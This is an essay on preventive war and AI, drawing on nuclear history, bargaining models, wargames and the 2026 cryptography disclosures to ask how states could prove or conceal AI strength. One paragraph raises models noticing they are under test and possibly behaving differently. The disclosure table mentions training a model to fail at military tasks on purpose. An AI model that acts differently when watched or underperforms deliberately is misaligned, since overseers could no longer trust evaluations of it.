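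The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. They also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of the program. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on February 28, 2026. The IAEA can no longer establish the size, composition or location of the uranium stockpile. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and inspectors have never seen. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling." Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites.

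A government considering a strike on a rival's AI project would face the same risk, since even a successful attack could replace a program the government partly understood with one it could not see. Preventive attacks on nuclear programs have nonetheless become more common. Doreen Horschig's dataset for *Turning a Blind Eye*, which covers 1942 to 2023, shows an overall increase even before the strikes on Iran.

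### Rivals the United States did not attack

Burdette and Demelash think that a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The only nuclear monopoly, held by the United States, ended without such a war. The United States knew from 1945 that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb. It misjudged when the Soviets would succeed, but it did not doubt that a Soviet bomb would transform the balance of power.

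The main obstacle was that an attack would not have solved the problem. In mid-1948 the United States had only about fifty atomic bombs, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities and concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. In the terms of Powell's model, the United States could not count on war to eliminate its rival and end the dispute permanently.

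The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 made the danger real while the United States was still far ahead. In 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. NSC 68, the government's main strategy paper of that year, considered a preventive war and rejected it, arguing that bombing alone would probably not force a Soviet surrender and that many Americans would find such a war repugnant. Moral objections, which the simple bargaining models leave out, may have mattered here.

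China was a much easier target because it was poor, it had fallen out with the Soviet Union, and its nuclear program depended on a few plants. President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sabotage by Taiwanese agents and even strikes with tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together against the program, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

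American intelligence on China's nuclear program was decent but imperfect. Satellites had photographed the test site, but analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, and it used uranium. An August 1964 estimate put the test after the end of the year, but it took place on October 16.

The policy changed because of a judgment about the bomb's likely effects. A State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not alter the military balance much, and that an attack would probably only delay the program. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test than attack without provocation. Secretary of State Dean Rusk then announced that a test might come soon, which reduced the shock when the test took place.

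Once American officials expected only a small shift in power, they had little reason to prevent it. This is encouraging for those who want governments to share realistic assessments of AI. But the consequences of being wrong also looked tolerable, since the United States would keep an overwhelming nuclear lead for many years. A government that feared losing its own deterrent to a rival's AI would have less room for error.

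### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 the United States believed it was falling behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, which could decide a war, and then found that it wasn't. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental nuclear missile. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years, and politicians began to talk of a "missile gap."

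Khrushchev was bluffing. His first long-range missile was clumsy and expensive, and he had decided to deploy very few. In August 1960 American satellites began to return photographs of Soviet territory, which gradually ruled out the large missile bases that analysts had feared. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was probably too high.

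The United States responded to the feared missile gap by speeding up its own missile program, not by attacking. Much of the faster program continued after better information had dispelled the fear.

The new estimates also showed that the Soviet Union was vulnerable. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, studied a surprise attack on the small Soviet nuclear force. On paper, the attack looked able to destroy nearly all of the force, but nobody could guarantee that it would destroy every weapon, and Kennedy did not adopt the plan. The study would have made little sense two years earlier, when Washington thought that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles.

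On October 21, 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, publicly revealed the American view that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could still strike back at least as hard as the Soviets had struck first. After the speech, Khrushchev could no longer expect to gain much by bluffing about missiles. He had dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier, so the speech did not cause that decision, although he may already have suspected what the Americans knew.

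The following year the Soviet Union secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which could reach much of the United States from there. Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba or to make up cheaply for his shortage of long-range missiles. If the shortage was an important motive, then exposing Soviet weakness helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Kennedy's advisers seriously discussed bombing the missile sites, and RAND includes the crisis among its cases of American preventive attack. After backing down, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles so quickly that by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

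In a modern version, the United States might fear that China had made a secret breakthrough. Proof that it had not would calm the United States, but it could also encourage American leaders to press their advantage and lead China to look for a quick and risky way to compensate.

### Simulated crises over AI

No state has yet attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI, so researchers have used games to explore how officials might behave. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, comes closest to testing disclosure. In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran simulated crises between nuclear powers with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers designed the games as a randomized trial, varying how much players knew about how far a rival had integrated AI into its military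 and intelligence agencies. The differences in AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

This suggests that officials in a crisis may focus more on the dispute than on the rival's AI. But a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose learning of a rival's advanced AI doubled the chance of an attack from 10 to 20 percent. With twenty games in each group, the researchers would expect two attacks in one group and four in the other, a difference that often arises by chance. The players were also imagining the military AI of 2023, not a system that might soon threaten their country's nuclear forces.

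Other games give players more freedom and are harder to interpret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which participants play out an AI race as governments and companies. The facilitators saw races become destabilizing and players reach international agreements that then proved fragile. These are the facilitators' impressions, without a comparison group, and the participants knew the game was about the dangers of AI.

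*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants respond to an acute crisis and a facilitator plays the US national security advisor. Their aim is to find out how the United States should prepare. Such exercises may show that American officials lack a plan or an important piece of intelligence, but they are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do.

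Some wargame designers now replace human players with AI models. According to an article in War on the Rocks, this allows hundreds of runs in hours, where human games might take months to produce dozens, and the many runs give a precise measure of the model being tested. That precision helps in studying how AI advisers behave, but it does not carry over to governments. If a model attacks in 30 percent of a thousand runs, we learn very little about how often a president would.

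### How AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear programs leave evidence that AI projects don't. Uranium can be weighed, reactors give off heat, and nuclear tests spread radioactive particles, which American aircraft detected within days of the Soviet test in 1949. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a government probably would not recognize the critical threshold in a rival's AI before the rival crossed it. The essay cites American surprise at Sputnik and, more recently, at the cheap and capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security also acknowledges that the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable.

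As in Bas and Coe's model, this could make preventive attacks rarer, but it could also make mistakes like the one over Iraq more common. Inspectors can confirm that a country has no enrichment plant much more easily than they can confirm that it has no secret use for its data centers.

AI also has no target comparable to Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programs each depended on a single facility, which Fuhrmann thinks made an attack much more promising, and the raid on Osirak killed only eleven people. American and Chinese AI companies use many sites that also serve ordinary businesses, so an attack might cut off customers from the attacker's own country.

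A state that falls behind in AI could steal its rival's technology instead of attacking. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs in the 1940s, but the Soviet Union still needed years to produce the plutonium. A state with enough computing power could run a stolen AI model almost at once. This makes theft a more attractive alternative to bombing than it was in the nuclear age, although a leading state that expected theft might become more secretive.

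The greatest difference from these past cases is that the United States and China already have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries without them, and there are few precedents for a planned attack on a nuclear-armed country. The closest precedent is from 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border and China had a small, primitive arsenal. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities, and one of its diplomats asked an American official how Washington would react. China agreed to talks that autumn, and the Soviet Union never attacked. Soviet leaders may have held back because the threat had brought China to talks, or because they decided that even a few surviving Chinese bombs posed too great a risk.

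Sabotage has a more worrying precedent. Around 2009, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's enrichment centrifuges by making them spin at the wrong speeds while operators saw normal readings. Neither government admitted responsibility, no war followed, and Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. An attacker hoping to slow a rival's AI could take this as evidence that sabotage is fairly safe, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

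## Whether states know their own AI-enabled military strength

The Stuxnet worm misled Iran for a time about its own centrifuges. Most bargaining models leave out such mistakes. In these models, a state knows its own strength, and the question is whether it can convince its rival. A government that doesn't know how much AI has strengthened its forces has only an uncertain estimate to hide or reveal.

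### When neither side knows

States' ignorance of their own military strength does not by itself cause war. Suppose neither A nor B knows how well its military AI would work, but both put A's chance of winning at 0.55. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing, both prefer any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 of it to fighting. Their estimate may be badly wrong, but they can still settle because they share it.

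Two states, A and B, may be unable to settle if they read the same evidence differently. Suppose both know that A's models score better on tests. They agree that A would win with probability 0.8 if those scores carry over to battle and 0.4 if they don't. A's analysts think the chance that the scores carry over is seven in eight, while B's analysts think it is one in eight. A therefore estimates its chance of winning at 0.75, while B estimates A's chance at 0.45. A will not accept less than 0.65, and B will not concede more than 0.55. The gap between their estimates, 0.30, is larger than the joint cost of war, 0.20, so no deal is acceptable to both, even though neither side is hiding anything.

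It also matters whether both sides are ignorant or only one. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) describes two countries and an unproven weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each country is equally likely to be able to attack with the weapon, to have only a defense against it, or to have neither. A country that can attack with it has a 90% chance of beating one with neither, but only a 30% chance of beating one with a defense. All other matchups are even. Either country can start a war, and if neither does, they keep an equal split of whatever they are disputing.

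Fey and Ramsay make the standard assumption that each country knows its own capabilities. Under that assumption, if war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, only countries that can attack with the weapon start wars, and war breaks out in five of the nine possible pairings. A country with only a defense prefers to keep its half, even though its average chance of winning is 0.57. Its advantage is over countries that will attack it anyway, and its chances against the others are even.

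The results change if countries don't know their own capabilities. If neither country knows, each puts its chance of winning at 0.5, which makes war worth 0.45, and they never fight. If only one knows, it attacks unless it has neither capability. The other country realizes that only a rival with neither capability would not attack. It would beat such a rival with probability 0.63, so it attacks too, and war is certain.

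| Who knows its own capability | Risk of war |
|---|---|
| Neither country | 0% |
| Only one country | 100% |
| Both countries | 56% |

The figures depend on the fixed split, and countries that could offer concessions might avoid some of these wars. Still, the example is a reason to worry about the period when one government has worked out what its own military AI can do and the other has not.

### Whether rational states can both expect to win

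When A gives itself a 0.75 chance of winning and B gives itself 0.55, they are mutually optimistic, which Blainey considered a main cause of war. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational states, because each should learn something from the other's willingness to fight.

They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough because it beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob, reasoning the same way, will play only if he has at least a 4, so with a 4 Alice can at best tie and still pay the fee. Both therefore need at least a 5. By the same reasoning, both then need a 6. But two sixes tie, so Alice and Bob never play.

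Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. If there were situations in which both states would choose to fight, each state's average chance of winning across those situations would have to be at least its share of a settlement plus its cost of war. The shares add up to 1, so the chances would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news. However, it assumes that the states had the same beliefs before either received private information, and that either state can choose a settlement instead of war.

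In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar object to the second assumption. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.25, and the available settlement gives B only 0.2. War is worth 0.25 to B, so B should fight. But in Fey and Ramsay's model, A can choose the settlement and B must accept it. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that peace holds in the model because one state can impose terms that the other finds worse than war.

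They also doubt that the lesson of the dice game applies to a crisis. Nobody with a low number gains by agreeing to play, so agreeing is good evidence of a high number. But a weak state may threaten war hoping that its rival will back down, so the rival can't infer much from the threat unless making it carries a real risk of war.

Slantchev and Tarar argue that mutual optimism leads to war through the kind of gamble described earlier, in which A demanded 0.8 from a B that might be strong. They call A optimistic when it thinks B is likely enough to be weak to justify the larger demand, and B optimistic when it is strong. War then occurs exactly when both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, reply that this is true almost by definition. They add that the risk of war falls as A grows more confident that B is weak. In the earlier example,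 the risk falls from 50 percent to 10 percent when A's estimate of the chance that B is strong falls by the same amount. They also show that war no longer coincides exactly with mutual optimism if B is even slightly unsure of A's strength.

Fey and Ramsay also point out that just before the fighting, once B has rejected the demand, A knows that B is strong and would rather offer more. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this is true only if B has two possible levels of strength. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and A thinks these have probabilities of 37, 33 and 30 percent. If war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, A first makes an offer that only the weakest B would accept. If B refuses, A raises its estimate that B is at its strongest to 48 percent. But A would guarantee peace with a larger offer only if that estimate were above 56 percent, so it is still optimistic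 enough to risk war.

Slantchev and Tarar seem right that private information can lead rational states into war, since a state that prefers war to the terms on offer can usually start one. But Fey and Ramsay are right that both sides' high estimates of their chances of winning don't fully explain a war. A theory also has to explain why neither side lowers its estimate when the other refuses to back down.

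One possible reason is that the two sides began with different beliefs about how war works. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, allow for this in a model where states bargain while they fight. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that different starting beliefs explain very little about why states fight. If the beliefs came from each country's education, history or experience, they are a kind of private information, and if they didn't, it is unclear where they came from. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defend their approach as a useful way to study how rational opponents might settle such a disagreement during a war.

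Smith and Stam's assumption is easier to defend for AI than for most weapons. No two states with advanced AI have fought each other, so analysts must rely on their general ideas about what wins wars. In the test-score example, B already knows that A's analysts trust the scores, so if A stands firm, B learns nothing new and has no reason to lower its estimate of its own chances. The inference that stops Alice and Bob from playing works only if a refusal to back down is evidence of something the other side doesn't know.

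### Why AI strength is hard for its owners to measure

A state can count its own chips and test its own models, so it knows more about its AI than its rival does. It may still know little about how much that AI would help in a war.

AI models become harder to assess as they improve. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, rates a model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model can complete half the time. Finding the limits of a model that can do a day's work therefore requires tasks that take experts longer than a day, and a reliable way to score the results. Computers can often check the results of software tasks, but a military task such as defending an island is harder to score because there are no known correct answers to check against and the enemy would be trying to make the system fail.

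Models may also detect that they are being tested, and some have written as much during tests. This doesn't prove that they behave differently when they do. But an army needs to know whether a system will follow orders in a real war, and good behavior in an exercise is weaker evidence of that if the system may have detected that it was an exercise.

A state's knowledge of its own AI is divided among organizations. A laboratory knows where its model tends to fail, but usually not which war plans depend on it. The defense ministry knows the plans, but may have only the laboratory's summary of the model's weaknesses. There may be nobody in the country who can estimate how much the model would change the state's chance of winning a war. The people with the best technical knowledge may also have a commercial reason to be optimistic.

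It also takes time to turn a capable model into a force that can use it. Officers have to connect the model to weapons and communications, train people to use it, and learn when to overrule it. Suppose this takes eighteen months, and the length of task that the newest models can handle doubles every six months. By the time the force was ready, the newest models could handle tasks eight times as long. Tests of those models would overstate what the force could do today, while experience with the existing force might be a poor guide to what it could do after its next upgrade. In a crisis, a government could easily confuse its present strength with its future strength, especially if the newest test results were the most impressive.

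Finally, a state may not know whether its systems will still work once a war begins. Fearon argues that commanders could become more cautious if they fear hidden intruders in their networks. In the test-score example, A put its chance of winning at 0.75. Suppose A realizes there is a one-in-three chance that B has compromised A's networks, which would cut A's chance of winning to 0.4. A's overall estimate falls to about 0.63, and it will now accept a share as low as 0.53. If B would still concede up to 0.55, a deal is possible again.

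A's doubt about its own systems lowers the risk of war here because A had been the more confident side. It would help less if B knew it had access to A's networks, because B would then demand more. It would also help little if it led A to strike early, before B could switch off any of A's systems.

### What sharing test results can do

A government that doesn't know its own AI-enabled military strength can't disclose it. It can share test scores, exercise results or records of failures, and give its own estimate of what they mean. Its rival may believe the estimate is sincere but still think it is wrong.

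If two states disagree about whether test scores predict performance in battle, more scores can widen their disagreement about who would win. Suppose A reveals an unreleased model with better scores, and both sides now agree that A would win with probability 0.9 if scores carry over to battle. A's analysts still put the chance that scores carry over at seven in eight, so A raises its estimate of its chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.84. B's analysts still put the chance that scores carry over at one in eight, so B raises its estimate of A's chance of winning only from 0.45 to 0.46. The gap between the two estimates grows from 0.30 to nearly 0.38.

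Evidence about whether scores carry over would help much more. Suppose that, instead of revealing the new model, A holds an exercise that B can observe, and the result is nine times as likely if scores carry over as if they don't. A's estimate rises to 0.79 and B's estimate of A's chance rises to about 0.63. The gap is 0.17, which is smaller than the joint cost of war, so they can settle on a share for A of between about 0.70 and 0.72. Equally strong evidence that scores don't carry over would lower both estimates and also leave a gap of 0.17. Weaker evidence might not be enough. A result only three times as likely if scores carry over would leave a gap of 0.26, which is too large for a deal.

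Sharing scores is therefore most useful when both governments agree on what the scores mean and one of them lacks the figures. When they disagree about what the scores mean, they would do better to hold exercises and agree beforehand on which results would change their minds, because otherwise each can explain away a result it doesn't like.

Learning the same fact can also increase disagreement between two governments that started with the same beliefs. Fey and Ramsay show this in their 2005 reply to Smith and Stam, with an example in which six situations are equally likely. State A's private information has narrowed them to two, and A would win in one of them, so A puts its chance of winning at 1/2. State B's private information has narrowed them to three, and A would win in only one, so B puts A's chance at 1/3. Both states then learn that one of the situations they both considered possible,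 in which A would lose, is not the true one. A is now sure it would win, while B puts A's chance at 1/2, so the gap between their estimates has grown from 1/6 to 1/2.

If war costs each side 0.1, a deal was possible before they shared this fact but not afterwards. Fey and Ramsay note that the two sides would eventually agree if they learned enough. This is an argument for sharing many results at once, because a government that releases one impressive result at a time may create a disagreement that only the later releases would have resolved.

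Accurate new information can also raise the risk of war when it reduces uncertainty. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) models a state, A, that makes a demand of another, B, without knowing its own chance of winning, which could be anything from 0 to 1. B knows the true figure. If war costs each side 0.1, A demands 0.9 and the risk of war is 80 percent. Now suppose A first receives a noisy signal, perhaps from an exercise or a spy. Good and bad news are equally likely and reduce A's uncertainty equally.

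The risk of war falls to 67 percent after good news and rises to 84 percent after bad news. Bad news leads A to cut its demand to 0.7, but B is now more likely to be strong, and the smaller demand is still too large for many strong opponents. On average, the signal lowers the risk to about 76 percent, but half the time it makes war more likely. With enough signals, the risk falls to zero. A government that wanted to use test results to calm a crisis would have to consider whether it had time for more than one test.

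In the example of the unproven weapon, the two countries never fought when neither knew its own strength, but war was certain when one found out. This suggests that an exchange could be more dangerous than no exchange if it taught only one government how to measure its own forces. Joint exercises are safer in this respect because both sides learn about their own systems at the same time.

Fighting also teaches states about their strength, but with terrible loss of life. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003), a war over relative strength ends when the opponents have learned enough about each other. They learn from offers and from battles, and they can manipulate the offers but not the results of the battles. Smith and Stam's model implies that future disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. But if AI keeps improving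 at its current rate, what two states learned about each other's forces in one war could be out of date within a year or two. States can learn with far less harm from military exercises, although a state can manipulate an exercise by withholding its best system.

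## Whether a state can prove where it stands in AI

A government that knows how strong its AI is still has to convince its rival, which knows that the government might gain by exaggerating or hiding its strength. Exaggeration is easier to rule out than concealment, because a state can prove that it has at least a certain model by letting the rival test it. It can't prove in the same way that it has no better one.

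A state that leads in AI may be able to prevent an attack by proving that its progress is slow, but this is hard to prove because most evidence about AI cannot rule out a faster program somewhere else.

### Evidence a rival can check

| Evidence | How a state could look stronger | How a state could look weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Published test scores | Train the model on the test questions, or publish only the best results | Publish scores for its second-best model |
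| Released weights | Hardly possible, because anyone can run the model | Release an old or deliberately weakened model |
| Data centers and power use | Build halls with few chips in them, or run chips on useless work | Use many small sites, or rent computing power abroad |
| A rival government's tests | Secretly send hard questions to a larger system, if the rival tests over the internet | Train the model to fail at military tasks |
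| Public demonstrations | Conceal how much people helped | Keep the best results secret |

Test scores are the weakest of these kinds of evidence when only the developer can run the model. Even an honest developer can mislead by choosing which scores to publish. If a model takes ten independent tests and has a 10 percent chance of scoring too high by luck on each, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one score will be too high. A score also doesn't show how much computing power the model needed. A model that answers a hard question in a minute on one machine is much more useful to an army than one that needs ten thousand chips for a day.

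Released weights are much better proof. A rival can run the model on its own computers, make sure that no person or larger system is helping, and train it further to bring out abilities the developer has suppressed. But the rival then has the model too, so a country that released its best model to prove an eight-month lead would lose much of that lead the same day. This kind of proof therefore suits a country that is slightly behind, which can show that it is close without giving away an advantage. China's open-weight models have this effect, whatever their developers' reasons for releasing them.

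A state can come closest to proving a maximum for its AI capabilities through its data centers. Training the largest models takes a lot of electricity, so a rival that could find all of the state's large sites would have a very rough upper limit on what the state could be training. Suppose the rival knows how much power the sites use, but not whether the chips do one or two units of work per watt, or what share of them, from 10 to 60 percent, is training new models. Its estimates of the computing power behind the next model could then vary by a factor of twelve. Better algorithms could also get more out of the same chips.

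A government is likely to trust its own tests of a foreign model more than the developer's claims. American officials didn't have to rely on China's word for CAISI's estimates that Chinese models were four to eight months behind. The published figures are less convincing to anyone else. The Chinese government can't tell whether CAISI left out a task on which a Chinese model did well. An American agency might also prefer to find a large lag, which makes American companies look good, or a small one, which strengthens the case for export controls.

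CAISI and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3 jointly, so both would have had to agree to distort the results, which makes distortion less likely. But their governments are allies, which weakens this safeguard, and neither agency could test anything Moonshot had not released.

### Demonstrating a capability without explaining it

A state or company can also prove what its AI can do by publishing something the AI has achieved. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use, so Anthropic could explain both without putting anyone at risk.

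Such results differ in how easily outsiders can check them. According to the Cryptography Engineering blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK takes only a few hours. An attack that merely needs less work than earlier ones, like the one on AES, is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof that it works, but experts still have to make sure the proof is about the right claim.

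On December 5, 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of their discoveries.

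Some of this was already public. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had issued a statement with two other agencies. The agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat."

The companies could have offered much stronger proof, for example by asking outsiders to create a secret key of the affected kind and then working out the key themselves. This would have shown that the attack worked without revealing how, but it would also have told everyone which algorithm to examine. It may not have been possible, because a weakness can make a code easier to break and still leave the attack too slow to carry out. The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat fits this possibility.

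The companies' behavior is some evidence that the discovery is real. Both had planned to take several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, but they now intend to finish by mid-2027. The NSA also told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up. Hurrying is expensive, so it would be strange to do it for a bluff. But the companies were going to switch anyway, so a bluff would cost them only the extra expense of switching sooner.

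A rival might also suspect that the United States wanted to steer it toward new codes the NSA could already break. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recalls that documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the agency had secretly put back doors into hardware and standards. The best evidence against such a trick is that the NSA is moving America's own secrets to post-quantum cryptography.

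### What British confirmation adds

On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.

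British confirmation of an American claim about AI capabilities puts a second government's reputation behind the claim, but Britain is a close American ally. Suppose China thought the claim had an even chance of being true. If Britain would always confirm a true claim, and would confirm a false one half the time to help the United States, its confirmation should raise China's estimate to 67 percent. Confirmation from a neutral laboratory that would also always confirm a true claim, but would confirm a false one only 5 percent of the time, should raise it to 95 percent.

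China has also publicly questioned the same agency's judgment. Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded in November to an NCSC warning about AI-assisted Chinese hacking by accusing Britain of politicizing cybersecurity. The ministry called the claims speculative. Chinese officials may privately respect the agency's technical work, but they would find it awkward to cite its judgment as proof.

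China might learn more from Britain's plans than from its statements. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030. If Britain thought attackers could soon use the discovery, it would probably have set an earlier date, so China could reasonably infer that Britain sees no emergency.

### What a rival learns and what it has to guess

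A Chinese analyst could still learn a good deal from the December announcements. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the strongest American models can find them fairly reliably. The companies also said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software, and that the US government's post-quantum standards do not share them. These details narrow the search for the weaknesses considerably, and knowing that they exist makes the search more worthwhile.

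Outsiders quickly narrowed the possibilities further. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes NSA guidance that told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. According to Soghoian, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this guidance that the hidden discovery may be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve had been broken, in the specialist's sense of the word. Both could be wrong, but a foreign intelligence agency can read the same guidance, and a government can hardly tell thousands of operators what to replace without hinting at what it fears.

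The rival still has to guess how much the discovery matters. It doesn't know what an attack would cost, whether anyone has carried one out, or what else the companies have found and kept to themselves. It also doesn't know how long the US government has had the information, so China might worry that American spies have been reading its messages for months. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA had found the weaknesses on its own and kept them secret. Only people with access to classified information could confirm this.

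Telling one government first gives it an advantage. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* gives an example in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if both find it. If neither knows where it is, each can expect half. If an AI tells one player, that player can expect three-quarters and the other a quarter. If it tells both, each can again expect half. The paper also shows that revealing part of the truth can sometimes help a defender when revealing all of it would not. The companies tried something similar by publicizing the remedy (adopting the new standards) while hiding the method of attack. But the US government spies as well as defends, so a rival has reason to resent being told after it.

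The discovery also reveals little about the wider military balance. A model that finds flaws in cryptography might help an army plan operations or track submarines, but nothing in the statement shows that it can. A rival could take the news as confirming what it already believed, whether that the United States has a decisive lead or that AI is mostly good at mathematics.

Even experts found the public evidence hard to interpret. On December 3, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Segal noted in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that many people had concluded too quickly that current encryption was at risk, although the agencies had said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA had separately warned of a "significant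 threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

The mixed messages were understandable because, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes, it is hard to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Operators had to take the problem seriously while bank customers stayed calm, and a foreign government would hear both messages. It could easily believe the alarming one and dismiss the reassuring one as public relations, or do the opposite.

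### The response in China

Chinese media covered the announcements quickly and mostly neutrally. The state broadcaster CGTN relayed the American warning in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). The news site ifeng (凤凰网) summarized the joint statement in *OpenAI与Anthropic联合声明：AI发现现有互联网加密技术弱点* (2026) and pointed out that the companies had not said which algorithms were affected or whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses in practice. The Chinese government does not seem to have said publicly whether it believes the claim.

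The Chinese AI developer MiniMax made a similar claim. According to *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026), an article on the portal 中华网 (China.com), MiniMax said that its latest internal model had found several previously unknown flaws in cryptographic algorithms and had turned theoretical attacks into ones that take seconds or minutes.

If MiniMax's fast attacks work, it could prove it by breaking a test key while outsiders watch, which would be easier than proving a theoretical weakness, as Anthropic and OpenAI would have to. Until MiniMax does so, American officials face much the same problem as Chinese ones. They have to decide whether an unreleased foreign model is as capable as its developer says, when the developer wants investors to believe it is.

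### Why silence can look like weakness

If a state could prove its strength without expense or risk, it might do so without being asked. In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. The sellers can stay silent, but they can't get away with lying, because buyers can check their claims. Those with the best goods therefore prove their quality. Buyers then expect less of the sellers who stay silent, which gives those with the next-best goods a reason to prove theirs, and so on until only those with the worst goods have nothing to gain from doing so. Economists call this process unraveling.

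Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and its rival will concede a share of the disputed territory equal to its estimate of that chance. If all states stayed silent regardless of their chances, the rival's estimate would be 0.5. Any state with a better chance would gain by proving it. The rival would then put a silent state's chance at 0.4, the average for those still silent, so states between 0.4 and 0.5 would also come forward. This would continue until the rival assumed that a silent state's chance was only 0.3.

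The same reasoning gave the opposite result when a rival feared the leader's growth. The leader then wanted to prove that its progress was slow, so the rival took silence as a sign that progress was fast. Rivals interpret silence based on what they think the state would most like to prove.

### Why rivals stay silent anyway

Unraveling stops early if a state loses something by proving its strength. In the same example, suppose it loses 0.1 because the rival can partly counter what it has been shown. States with a chance above 0.5 still disclose, but weaker ones do better to stay silent and let the rival estimate their chance at 0.4. If the loss is 0.2 or more, no state discloses.

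A state often stands to lose a lot by proving its AI capabilities. If it reveals a secret intrusion, its rival can shut it out. A laboratory that shows how its model was trained makes the model easier to copy. A state that opens its largest data center to visitors also shows them the cooling and power equipment an attacker would want to hit.

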